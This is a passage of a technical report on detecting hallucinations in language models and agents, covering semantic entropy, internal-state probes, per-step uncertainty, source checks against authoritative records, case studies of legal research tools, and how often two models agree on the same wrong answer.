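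The drop in semantic entropy that Chakrabarti found within long answers is a weaker version of this pattern. In that single-author preprint, Claude used web search to check the claims of four small Qwen3 models. Later fabrications in a run had 28 to 34 percent lower semantic entropy than the first. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later fabrications were harder to flag and also more common, with 10,900 across the four models compared with 2,858 first ones.

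The preprint's explanation is that a model's uncertainty rises sharply at the start of a fabrication and then fades almost at once. Half of the increase in next-token entropy disappeared in less than one token, because once the model has written an invented name, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. The difference between its probabilities and those of a larger model took about three tokens to fall by half. A detector that uses only the model's own probabilities is therefore more likely to catch the first false claim than later ones.

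The drop in semantic entropy is small, at about 0.1 nats. For comparison, if nine of ten answers agree and one differs, the discrete entropy is 0.33 nats. Chakrabarti also gives no semantic entropy for supported claims, so the figures don't show whether later fabrications are hard to tell from true statements. Nobody has yet checked the claim labels by hand, and the models ran with reasoning mode off. The result is plausible and fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that models defend mistakes they would recognise in a fresh conversation, but it needs testing on larger models and on agents that use tools.

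It seems sensible to measure an agent's semantic entropy when a fact first enters the trajectory. A check at the end, with the whole trajectory in the context, may show only that the model's answers are consistent with its earlier ones. In the refund example, the software would have to sample answers about the returns period before the plan was added to the prompt, or sample them again with the plan removed.

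### False alarms when several answers are right

High entropy means that the answers differ, as they should when a question has several good answers. Suppose a traveller asks a travel agent's chatbot to suggest a hotel near the airport, and ten samples name five real hotels twice each. The entropy is 1.61 nats. The ten answers about the returns policy had an entropy of only 0.90, even though they gave three different rules and at most one could be right. Any threshold that flags the returns policy answers will also flag the good hotel suggestions.

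An ambiguous question can also raise semantic entropy. If a customer with two subscriptions asks when "my subscription" ends, the model may give each end date half the time. Each date is correct for one of the subscriptions, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The alarm is still useful, because the agent should ask which subscription the customer means before it cancels anything. A system that treated the score only as evidence of hallucination would not ask, and might send the case to a reviewer unnecessarily.

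Benchmarks probably understate the problem, because their designers mostly choose questions with one accepted answer, as in trivia quizzes. The 2024 tests may have included a few ambiguous questions by accident, because SQuAD, the general-knowledge set, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered without seeing the passages. But none of the five sets contained requests for suggestions, advice or creative writing, which are common in ordinary use.

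Semantic entropy can flag a correct answer even when the question has only one answer. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, although they had already established that the model knew the answers. Lowering the entropy threshold to catch more confident errors would also flag more of these correct answers.

A company can reduce false alarms by applying semantic entropy only where there should be one right answer, such as the number of days in a policy, a customer's account status or the dose of a drug. It can leave the method off for requests with several good answers, such as hotel suggestions. When a task mixes the two, the software can check only the factual part. For instance, it could check whether a suggested hotel has an airport shuttle without treating the choice of hotel as an error.

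### What share of errors the method can reach

Farquhar and colleagues can fairly reply to the results on self-consistent errors that they never claimed to detect such errors. They designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations and said in 2024 that it does not guarantee factuality. They considered the AUROC of 0.79 a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test also counted errors it was never meant to find.

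This defends the method, but its usefulness still depends on how many errors are confabulations. In 2024 the researchers argued indirectly that confabulations were a main category of error. Semantic entropy beat their trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of error, and this suggested that other kinds were not very common.

Later results have weakened that argument. Tan and colleagues trained a probe that matched semantic entropy on inconsistent errors and did far better on self-consistent ones, even on questions from a different set. Their probe was a more flexible classifier than the one from 2024, and they chose whichever of the model's layers worked best, while the earlier classifier used only the final layer. The 2024 classifier may have lost because it was weak, in which case we can infer little from its loss about the mix of errors.

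Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So larger models made fewer errors overall, but a greater share of their errors were self-consistent, which semantic entropy can't detect.

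Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 60 self-consistent errors on a test, and a larger one makes 60 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors, 120 instead of 360, but half of them are self-consistent instead of a sixth. If semantic entropy keeps its average AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.67. A company that upgraded its model could therefore see its detector become less accurate, even though neither the detector nor the task had changed.

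Training that rewards only right answers may have the same effect, because it can make samples agree more than they should. In Chakrabarti's figures, the average semantic entropy of the first fabrication in a run was 0.365 nats in the smallest of four models and 0.255 in the largest. Without figures for true claims, it is unclear whether the lower entropy made the fabrications harder to detect.

None of these studies measured the mix of errors in the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis reports how often such models answer hard questions wrongly, but not whether they would give the same wrong answer when asked again. The trend in smaller models suggests that confabulations are a smaller share of errors now than in 2024, but this is an extrapolation, and developers have also trained newer models to abstain more often, which could remove either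 kind of error.

A company can measure how often its own agent repeats the same wrong answer. It would collect a few hundred answers that staff have found to be wrong, ask the model each question fifteen more times, and calculate the share of errors that never change. If that share is 20 percent, semantic entropy could catch most of the errors. If it is 70 percent, the company would do better to use the extra computation to check answers against its own records.

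## Cheaper estimates, and uncertainty over many steps

Semantic entropy's developers estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. A company might accept that for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But an agent may call its model 30 times on a single task, so ten samples per call would add 300 generations to the original 30. If the model reasons at length before each step, every sample has to repeat that reasoning. A server can reduce the computation by processing a long prompt once and then drawing several short continuations from it, but even then few companies would want to pay for ten samples at every step.

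Sampling ten complete runs of the task instead would also take about 300 generations. Exploring ten alternatives at each step and continuing from every one would produce a thousand branches after three steps.

### Calls that are unsafe to repeat

Asking a model to write the same tool call ten times is harmless as long as the software doesn't execute the calls. Repeated sampling is harder when later steps need the result, because ten complete runs of the refund agent could pay the customer ten times.

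An agent can usually repeat calls that only read information, such as looking up an order or searching a policy site, although the data may change in between. It can't safely repeat a payment, an email or a deletion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives transferring money and deleting data as examples of calls that may be irreversible. Some changes, such as setting a customer's address, have the same effect when done twice as when done once, but only if the values match. If the samples contain different addresses, the database will keep whichever one arrived last.

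A company can let the agent run its samples against a copy of the live systems, provided the copy is separate from them. The PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would be confined to such a copy.

### Reading the score from the model's internal state

A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal state as the model writes a single answer. Developers compute semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, then train the classifier to predict those scores from the saved internal states. The trained probe can then estimate semantic entropy for new questions without extra samples.

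Nobody has to mark the training answers as right or wrong, so these probes are easier to set up than the ones Tan and colleagues trained. But a probe that imitated semantic entropy perfectly would also miss self-consistent errors. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy and its probe with an estimator trained directly on whether answers were wrong. The estimator also reads the model's internal state, but at each step of an agent's run. It ranked errors better than either alternative in all three tests, which used question-answering tasks and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It needed only 512 labelled training questions per test, which many companies could probably collect.

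In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label such items in thousands of long answers, and the probes learned to predict the labels from the writing model's internal state at each token. An item's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error may be in just one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

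The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged. The stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model, so it can slightly change what the model writes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
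| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did well in maths even though they were trained only on factual questions. Semantic entropy also did much better in maths here than in OpenHalDet. It scored 0.85 on Llama 3.1 8B, one of two smaller Llama models on which it averaged 0.51 in OpenHalDet. The two teams may have sampled or clustered the answers differently.

Even the best probe catches only 72 percent of the invented items in long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine ones. In an answer with 27 genuine items and three invented ones, it would find about two of the three and raise about three false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. When they stopped the model whenever a score passed a threshold, any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.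 Some of the measured errors may come from the labels, since a human annotator agreed with only 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels.

The probes also don't target false relations between real items. For example, an agent might write that a manager approved a refund when she did not, without inventing any name or date. It is unclear whether a probe trained on public facts would notice a wrong number of days in a private returns policy.

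### Stopping early when answers agree

Taking ten samples for every question uses as much computation on easy questions as on hard ones. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) vary the number of samples. Their software keeps a statistical model of how the answers divide among meanings and stops sampling once the variance falls below a threshold. It also deliberately varies how it samples, to look for meanings that repeated sampling might miss.

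A much simpler rule shows why the software can stop sampling early when the first answers agree. Suppose that, before sampling, it treats every probability of the answer "30 days" as equally likely. If the first n answers are all "30 days", Bayes' rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. This chance is 80 percent after three answers and 92 percent after ten, so the last seven samples add only 12 percentage points.

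In tests on four question sets, Sun and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as existing methods to detect hallucinations about as well when few samples were allowed. With the same number of samples, its AUROC was 12.6 percent higher on average. Needing fewer samples helps, but five per call would still add 150 generations to the 30-call task.

Stopping early also makes it easier to miss a rarer answer. In the earlier example, where the model answers "30 days" 80 percent of the time, the first three answers will all be "30 days" about half the time, but all ten will match that answer only about one time in nine. Self-consistent errors are worse still, because the answers always agree and the software stops as soon as its rule allows.

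### Grading similarity between answers

Standard semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different in meaning, which is why it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB example. Several newer measures use degrees of similarity instead. They can get more information from each sample, though they don't reduce the number of samples.

One of these, kernel language entropy, puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, scales it so its diagonal sums to 1, and calculates entropy from its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers are unrelated, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two equal clusters. If they mean the same thing, s is 1 and the entropy is 0. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33 nats, so a small difference in detail no longer counts as a complete disagreement.

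Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, argue that this loses information because similarity is the same in both directions, while entailment may hold in only one, as with the full date and the year. Their method draws a graph with arrows between the answers, weights each arrow by the probability of entailment, and removes the weak ones. It then considers a random walk along the arrows. If π(v) is the long-run share of time that the walk spends at answer v, the simplest version of the score is

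H = −Σ π(v) log₂ π(v)

The full version, structural entropy, arranges the answers in a tree of groups and subgroups and looks for the tree that gives the shortest description of the walk. Answers that form clear groups and subgroups score lower than loosely related answers, even when hard clustering would give both sets the same entropy. Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives, including kernel language entropy, in tests on 29 combinations of model and data set.

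*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) also allows for answers that did not appear in the sample, the problem that McCabe and colleagues addressed with a formula from ecology. It uses evidence theory, which can give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. For instance, the answer "about a month" could support "30 days" and "four weeks" jointly. Some weight can also go to the possibility that the model would give an answer outside the sample. The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier measures.

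Better clustering alone can help a good deal. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked each question in three paraphrased forms, drew eight answers to each form, and grouped the 24 answers using exact matches, a numerical measure of similarity and entailment. On trivia questions with Qwen3-14B, this raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.89. Most of the overall gain came from the clustering, and paraphrasing without the new clustering lowered the AUROC in three of six tests.

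The new clustering made the largest difference when the model had a passage to answer from, which is closer to how a support agent works with a policy page. In this test, plain semantic entropy scored only 0.61 for Llama 3 8B and 0.53 for Qwen3-14B. The new clustering raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.71 without any paraphrasing.

### Adding up uncertainty over a trajectory

A score for one answer doesn't say how likely a whole task is to fail. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, define the uncertainty of a trajectory as a sum:

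U(trajectory) = U(start) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)]

U(start) covers the task and the user's first message. An action is anything the agent does at step i, including asking a question, and an observation is what a tool or the user returns. Each action's uncertainty is conditional on the record so far, and each observation's is conditional on both that record and the action. The terms can be added if U is entropy or the negative logarithm of a probability, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its parts.

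The sum can be the same for an agent that guesses and one that checks. Suppose the refund agent doesn't have the delivery date for an order, which is equally likely to be recent enough for a refund or too old. If the agent guesses, its action has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and it will be wrong half the time. If it looks up the date, the result has an entropy of 0.69 nats before the agent sees it, but the decision that follows has none because the date settles the question. Oh and colleagues similarly criticise most existing measures for letting uncertainty build up from step to step without allowing for the steps that reduce it.

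Observations are also hard to score because the agent's model does not produce them. It can estimate how probable a customer's message was, but when the researchers simulated the customer with another language model, the two models' estimates for the same messages differed markedly.

They tested three simple measures on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses a company's tools to help a simulated customer. The measures were the negative log-probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy of its token choices, and its stated confidence. Each was aggregated over the run but covered only the agent's own output, so the experiment did not test the full sum. The table gives each measure's AUROC for predicting task failure.

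| Model and task | Tasks completed | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these figures are not much better than guessing. The last row is especially uncertain because only about one task in thirty failed. In telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failing runs than towards the end of successful ones, so a company that checked only the last few steps could have been falsely reassured.

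This test did not include semantic entropy. Oh and colleagues call methods based on repeated sampling "infeasible" over long tasks because of their cost. That is reasonable for sampling at every step, but sampling at a few chosen steps may still be feasible.

Reliable confidence at each step would not be enough to predict the outcome of the whole task. Suppose an agent states 80 percent confidence at each of two steps and is right 80 percent of the time at both. Its confidence is well calibrated at each step, but its chance of getting both right depends on how the errors are related. That chance is 64 percent if the errors are independent, 80 percent if they always occur together, and 60 percent if they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a different counterexample. In its experiments with four models and up to 50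 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all stages of the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Sampling the next action

Before an agent issues a refund, the software can pause the function call, have the model generate it nine more times, and compare the function and arguments across all ten versions. Checking only this important step takes nine extra generations, instead of the hundreds needed to check every step of the task.

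Ye and colleagues tested this on a standard set of function-calling problems, using eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They marked the model's preferred call right or wrong, and drew ten more calls at temperature 1 to compute semantic entropy. Clustering by entailment worked badly, so they grouped calls with identical text, or calls with the same function and arguments in any order. The table gives the average AUROC on the four kinds of solvable problem combined.

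| Score | Sampled calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred call | none | 0.76 |
| The same, using only tokens that affect the meaning | none | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, identical text | 10 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, same function and arguments | 10 | 0.74 |
| Share of calls in the largest cluster, same function and arguments | 10 | 0.74 |

The probability of a single call did slightly better than semantic entropy from ten samples, though with only eight models the difference was not statistically significant on these problems. Function calls leave little room for variation, because the prompt lists the functions and the format is fixed. The average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. If the only doubtful token in a call has a probability of 0.9, the software can read that figure directly, but ten samples will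 all agree, and so show no uncertainty, about a third of the time. With 30 samples, or a temperature of 1.5, semantic entropy did about as well as the plain probability on solvable problems.

Holding back the most doubtful 30 percent of calls, as ranked by the best single-call score, raised accuracy from just under 92 percent to 96 percent on the simplest problems, and from 79 to 86 percent on problems that needed several calls and offered some unnecessary functions. But with 1,000 of the simplest requests, a company would hold back about 250 correct calls along with about 50 wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for large payments but not for looking up an order.

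The problems involved only one turn, so the results don't show how well these scores work after errors have accumulated over 20 steps. It is also harder to decide which actions are equivalent in a real agent. Searches for "returns policy" and "refund rules" may serve the same purpose even though their arguments differ. Lin, Lan and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs a rule written for the task. They also found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can recognise wrong actions.

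If the main doubt is which tool to use, the software may not need samples. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computes entropy over an agent's 17 possible actions (16 tools and a reply to the user). It calculates each action's probability from the model's probabilities for starting a tool call and for each tool's name. If the probabilities are 70 percent for a reply, 20 percent for an order lookup and 10 percent for a refund, the entropy is 0.80 nats. This measure excludes varied wording in the agent's reasoning and predictable formatting, both of which distort entropy over tokens. It also excludes the arguments passed to the tool, so it can't be used to detect doubt about the amount of a refund.

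None of these scores would have helped much with the false 60-day rule, because a model with that rule in its plan may write the same refund call every time. The software still has to sample claims like this one separately, without the plan in the prompt. It can do the same for important claims in a final answer before the agent sends it.

### Passing doubt to the next step

A plan that states 60 days as a fact gives later steps no sign of doubt. The method that gives *LProp* its name passes on several candidate answers with their weights, together with information from the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a trained component revises the weights without drawing new samples. In one form of the update, the new weight of candidate i is proportional to

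wᵢ × exp(ρᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the old weight, and ρᵢ measures how strongly the new evidence supports that candidate. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.7 on 60 days and 0.3 on 30 days, then finds a policy page for which ρ is 2 for 30 days and 0 for 60 days. The weight on 30 days rises to 0.76, and the agent can change its answer.

Shi and colleagues compared their method with four other ways of carrying uncertainty forward, using four question sets and two small open models. Their method had the highest AUROC in all eight tests and used the fewest tokens on average in each. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. But the tests were question-answering problems that the researchers had split into stages, with some evidence held back until later, so the method still needs testing on agents that call real tools. It can also choose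 only among the candidates it started with, so if 30 days was not one of them, it could not choose that answer even with the policy page as evidence.

### What commercial models withhold

Like the probes of Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy probes and LProp don't work on rented models whose internal state is inaccessible. Calculating the probability of a call or the entropy over 17 actions requires token probabilities, which Oh and colleagues say most leading models do not consistently provide.

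Other checks can't be used when an agent's reasoning is hidden. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin had a language model compare how abstract different pieces of an agent's reasoning were, then used the pattern over time to predict failure. They predicted a software engineering agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89, but the method failed on a set of hard science questions and on the reasoning of Qwen3-30B. The method needs readable reasoning, but not token probabilities or the model's internal state. If a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, a reviewer also can't see whether the reasoning introduced a false assumption.

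Sampling also takes more computation when the model's reasoning is hidden. Software with access to the reasoning can keep it fixed and resample only the action, or remove a doubtful assumption and try again. Without that access, the model generally has to produce new reasoning for every sample.

The company could still run a probe on a second, open model. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text from another model. However, they tested this only among five open models, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models lacked the knowledge to recognise correct facts. For tool calls, the company can use the discrete version of semantic entropy or count how many of the ten calls agree. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the count did almost as well as the entropy.

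## Checking answers against authoritative sources and other models

Semantic entropy can show a model's uncertainty about an answer, but not whether the answer is true. A source check compares a claim with an authoritative document, database or record. For example, to find out whether the shop accepts returns within 60 days, software has to look up the policy. Where no suitable record exists, a company can compare the answer with a different model's, or have that model judge it. This cross-model check is easier to set up, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes.

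### The steps of a source check

To check an answer, software splits it into separate claims, chooses a source for each, retrieves the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the claim. It then passes, corrects or withholds the claim. A wrong answer printed by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools, shows what can go wrong at each step. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, wrote that if a driver can't produce identification, a limited search of places in the car where the driver may have hidden a wallet is reasonable. It added that the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and cited another California case, *People v. Lopez*. *Lopez* is a real case, but in it the court overturned *Arturo D.*

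The answer makes at least three claims: that such searches are lawful, that the court in *Arturo D.* upheld one, and that *Lopez* supports the rule. The claim about *Arturo D.* is historically accurate. If the software extracts only that claim, it will pass an answer whose practical advice is wrong.

The right source here is a database that records which decisions later courts have overturned. A collection of cases that ended before *Lopez* would fully support the advice about searches. The refund agent's software could likewise check answers against either the shop's current policy or an old copy left on the server.

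A search may return the wrong passage even when it has the right source. Most search systems look for similar wording. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. A search of *Lopez* could return a paragraph in which the court describes the old rule before rejecting it.

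A checking model that saw only that paragraph might reasonably mark *Lopez* as supporting the claim. Models also misread clear passages. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a competing tool from Thomson Reuters, wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

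Once the software finds that *Lopez* contradicts the answer, it can correct or withhold the answer, but it shouldn't just delete the citation. Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the reader with a false statement and no case to look up. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law.

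When an agent has used a false rule, its software has to correct the rule, remove the steps that relied on it and run them again. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" in the refund agent's plan is not enough if the conclusion that the customer qualifies is still in the context.

### Exact checks and judgements of meaning

A program can check whether "8 Cal. 5th 353", the citation for *Lopez*, refers to a real decision by looking it up in a register, without a language model. It can check an order number or a part number in the same way. But a person or a model has to judge whether *Lopez* supports a rule about searching cars, because that depends on meaning. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates the question of whether a source exists, which is all that a working link can show, from two others: whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it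 is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do.

Checking that sources exist may catch very few bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without access to search. In answers to 350 of its questions, the models gave 5,140 numbered citations of legal norms, such as articles of a statute. A judging model classed 53.2 percent as correct, 45.2 percent as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent as nonexistent. A program that checked only for existence would therefore have caught about 3 percent of the bad citations.

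The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3 percent for GPT-5.4 to 23.1 percent for Nemotron 49B, an open model from Nvidia. The true figures may be somewhat lower. Legal experts who checked a sample agreed with the judging model's verdict on 91 percent of the answers that cited a norm. They confirmed every bad citation it had flagged, so the disagreements were all bad citations it had missed.

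Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, found that models without web access gave working links only 40 to 70 percent of the time, so opening each link would have exposed many false references. Search seems to remove mainly the errors that are easiest to detect. GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent links, but about 30 percent of its statements had no support in any source it cited.

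If the record has the right fields, an exact check can confirm more than existence. Before issuing a refund, a program can check that the order exists, belongs to this customer, arrived within the returns period and cost the amount the agent is about to refund. Models may also be least accurate on facts that a register could supply. In the Colombian test, short answers naming the judge who decided a case scored an average of 0.24 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers about whether a norm exists scored 0.28, compared with 0.51 for answers explaining the difference between two legal concepts.

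Comparing values can also go wrong. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), of the Canadian bank CIBC, give the example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25 percent when the latest data show 5 percent. Software can flag the difference automatically, but only if it can establish that both figures are meant to be for the same day. Medical records add differences in units and abbreviations. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note that "OD" means once daily in Britain but the right eye in North America. An instruction for eye drops could therefore match the wording of a reference exactly but have a different meaning.

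Neither kind of check finds what an answer leaves out. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that looked for potentially harmful drug interactions in real patients' medication lists. Established clinical databases found 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. All 80 could pass a source check, and the answers would still omit at least 200. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may well find more, but the software should still send the whole medication list to the database instead of checking only the interactions the model mentioned.

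### Automating the check

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an early and influential version of automated claim checking. They split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculate the share that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = number of supported facts / total number of facts

Whole sentences are too large to check as single units. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

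Human annotators first applied the method to biographies of 183 people, using Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent. PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, scored 71.5 percent, although it could have scored 100 by copying from the right Wikipedia pages. Its citations did not help distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones, since 36.0 percent of the former and 37.6 percent of the latter had a citation. These systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

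FActScore assumes that it is beyond debate whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. The last assumption doesn't suit agents. An email from the refund agent could state 20 facts, including the customer's name, the product and the delivery date, and get only the returns period wrong. The email would score 95 percent, and the shop would still lose the money. It makes more sense to check the few claims the action depends on and require all of them to pass.

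Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also had language models do it. The best automated version put ChatGPT's score at 58.7 percent, almost the same as the human figure. But a checker can get the average right even if many individual judgements are wrong. If it accepts 10 false facts in a hundred and rejects 10 true ones, it reports the correct percentage while misjudging 20 facts. These errors matter little to a researcher ranking models, but they matter to a company deciding whether to send a particular email. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which is more dangerous than rejecting supported ones.

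Wu and colleagues applied a similar procedure, SourceCheckup, to medical citations. GPT-4 wrote a question from each of 1,200 web pages, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and counted a statement as supported if at least one of the sources listed for that answer backed it. About 50 to 90 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported statement, depending on the model. GPT-4 with search did best, though nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

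To test the checker, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view on 88 percent of them, which was higher than the average agreement between doctors. Even so, if 10 claims in 100 lacked support and the checker were 88 percent accurate on both supported and unsupported claims, it would flag about 9 unsupported claims and 11 supported ones.

A current model would probably check answers more accurately than the GPT-4 of early 2024. Medical answers written from retrieved documents can still contain false statements. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks such answers claim by claim.

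A checker needs to distinguish between a source that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, and the source didn't mention about a quarter of them. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which may well be true, but his Wikipedia page had nothing about it. Annotators had mislabelled three of the 30, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent about how many awards a film had won.

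The more complete a source is, the more strongly a missing entry counts against a claim. If an order number is not in a shop's order database, the order almost certainly doesn't exist. Wikipedia leaves out most of what is true about most people, so a claim's absence there is only weak evidence that it is false. Cursor's terms of service should list any limit on the number of devices, so not finding a one-device rule there would have been a good reason to hold back Sam's email.

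### Why retrieval alone is not a check

Many companies try to prevent hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's context before the model writes an answer. An agent with a search tool works similarly. The documents give the model better information, but the software doesn't compare the finished answer with them unless it includes a separate step to do so. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted what it had just told Jake Moffatt.

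Legal publishers made strong claims for this approach. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not select the ones the tools failed. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

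| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often overall as Lexis+ AI, but it often gave no complete answer, and nearly half of the complete answers it did give were hallucinated. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not case law, which probably explains why it gave so few complete answers.

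The researchers chose difficult questions, so these rates probably overstate how often lawyers would see errors in everyday use. The tests also date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The Colombian results suggest that the best models have since become much better at citing the right law from memory, but those models had no search tools, so the comparison is indirect.

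In several cases the tools retrieved a relevant document but described it incorrectly. Westlaw's tool answered that the Supreme Court had established in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. Ask Practical Law AI applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion law after the Supreme Court had abandoned it, even though the tool cited three articles that discussed the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

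A search can also return a real document when no correct one exists. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. Checking the judge's name would have caught the error, which an exact check on the citation would have missed.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, often after it had found suitable documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of those from Lexis+ AI, and sources that did not apply, such as cases from the wrong court or under the wrong statute, contributed to 38 percent. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool has a greater need for a separate check that each statement matches its source.

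That check can also fail if it relies on the same documents as the agent. Suppose the refund agent retrieves an old policy page and accurately copies its 60-day figure. A checking model given the same page will pass the claim. The company has to record which page is in force, and the checker should retrieve that page itself instead of using the one the agent found.

### What agreement between models proves

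When two models independently give the same answer to a hard question, how much more we should trust that answer depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions, and they will pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases. About 2 percent of the answers they agree on will then be wrong. If they find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 12 percent and pick the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, about 9 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

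| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Different answers | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 2% | 9% |
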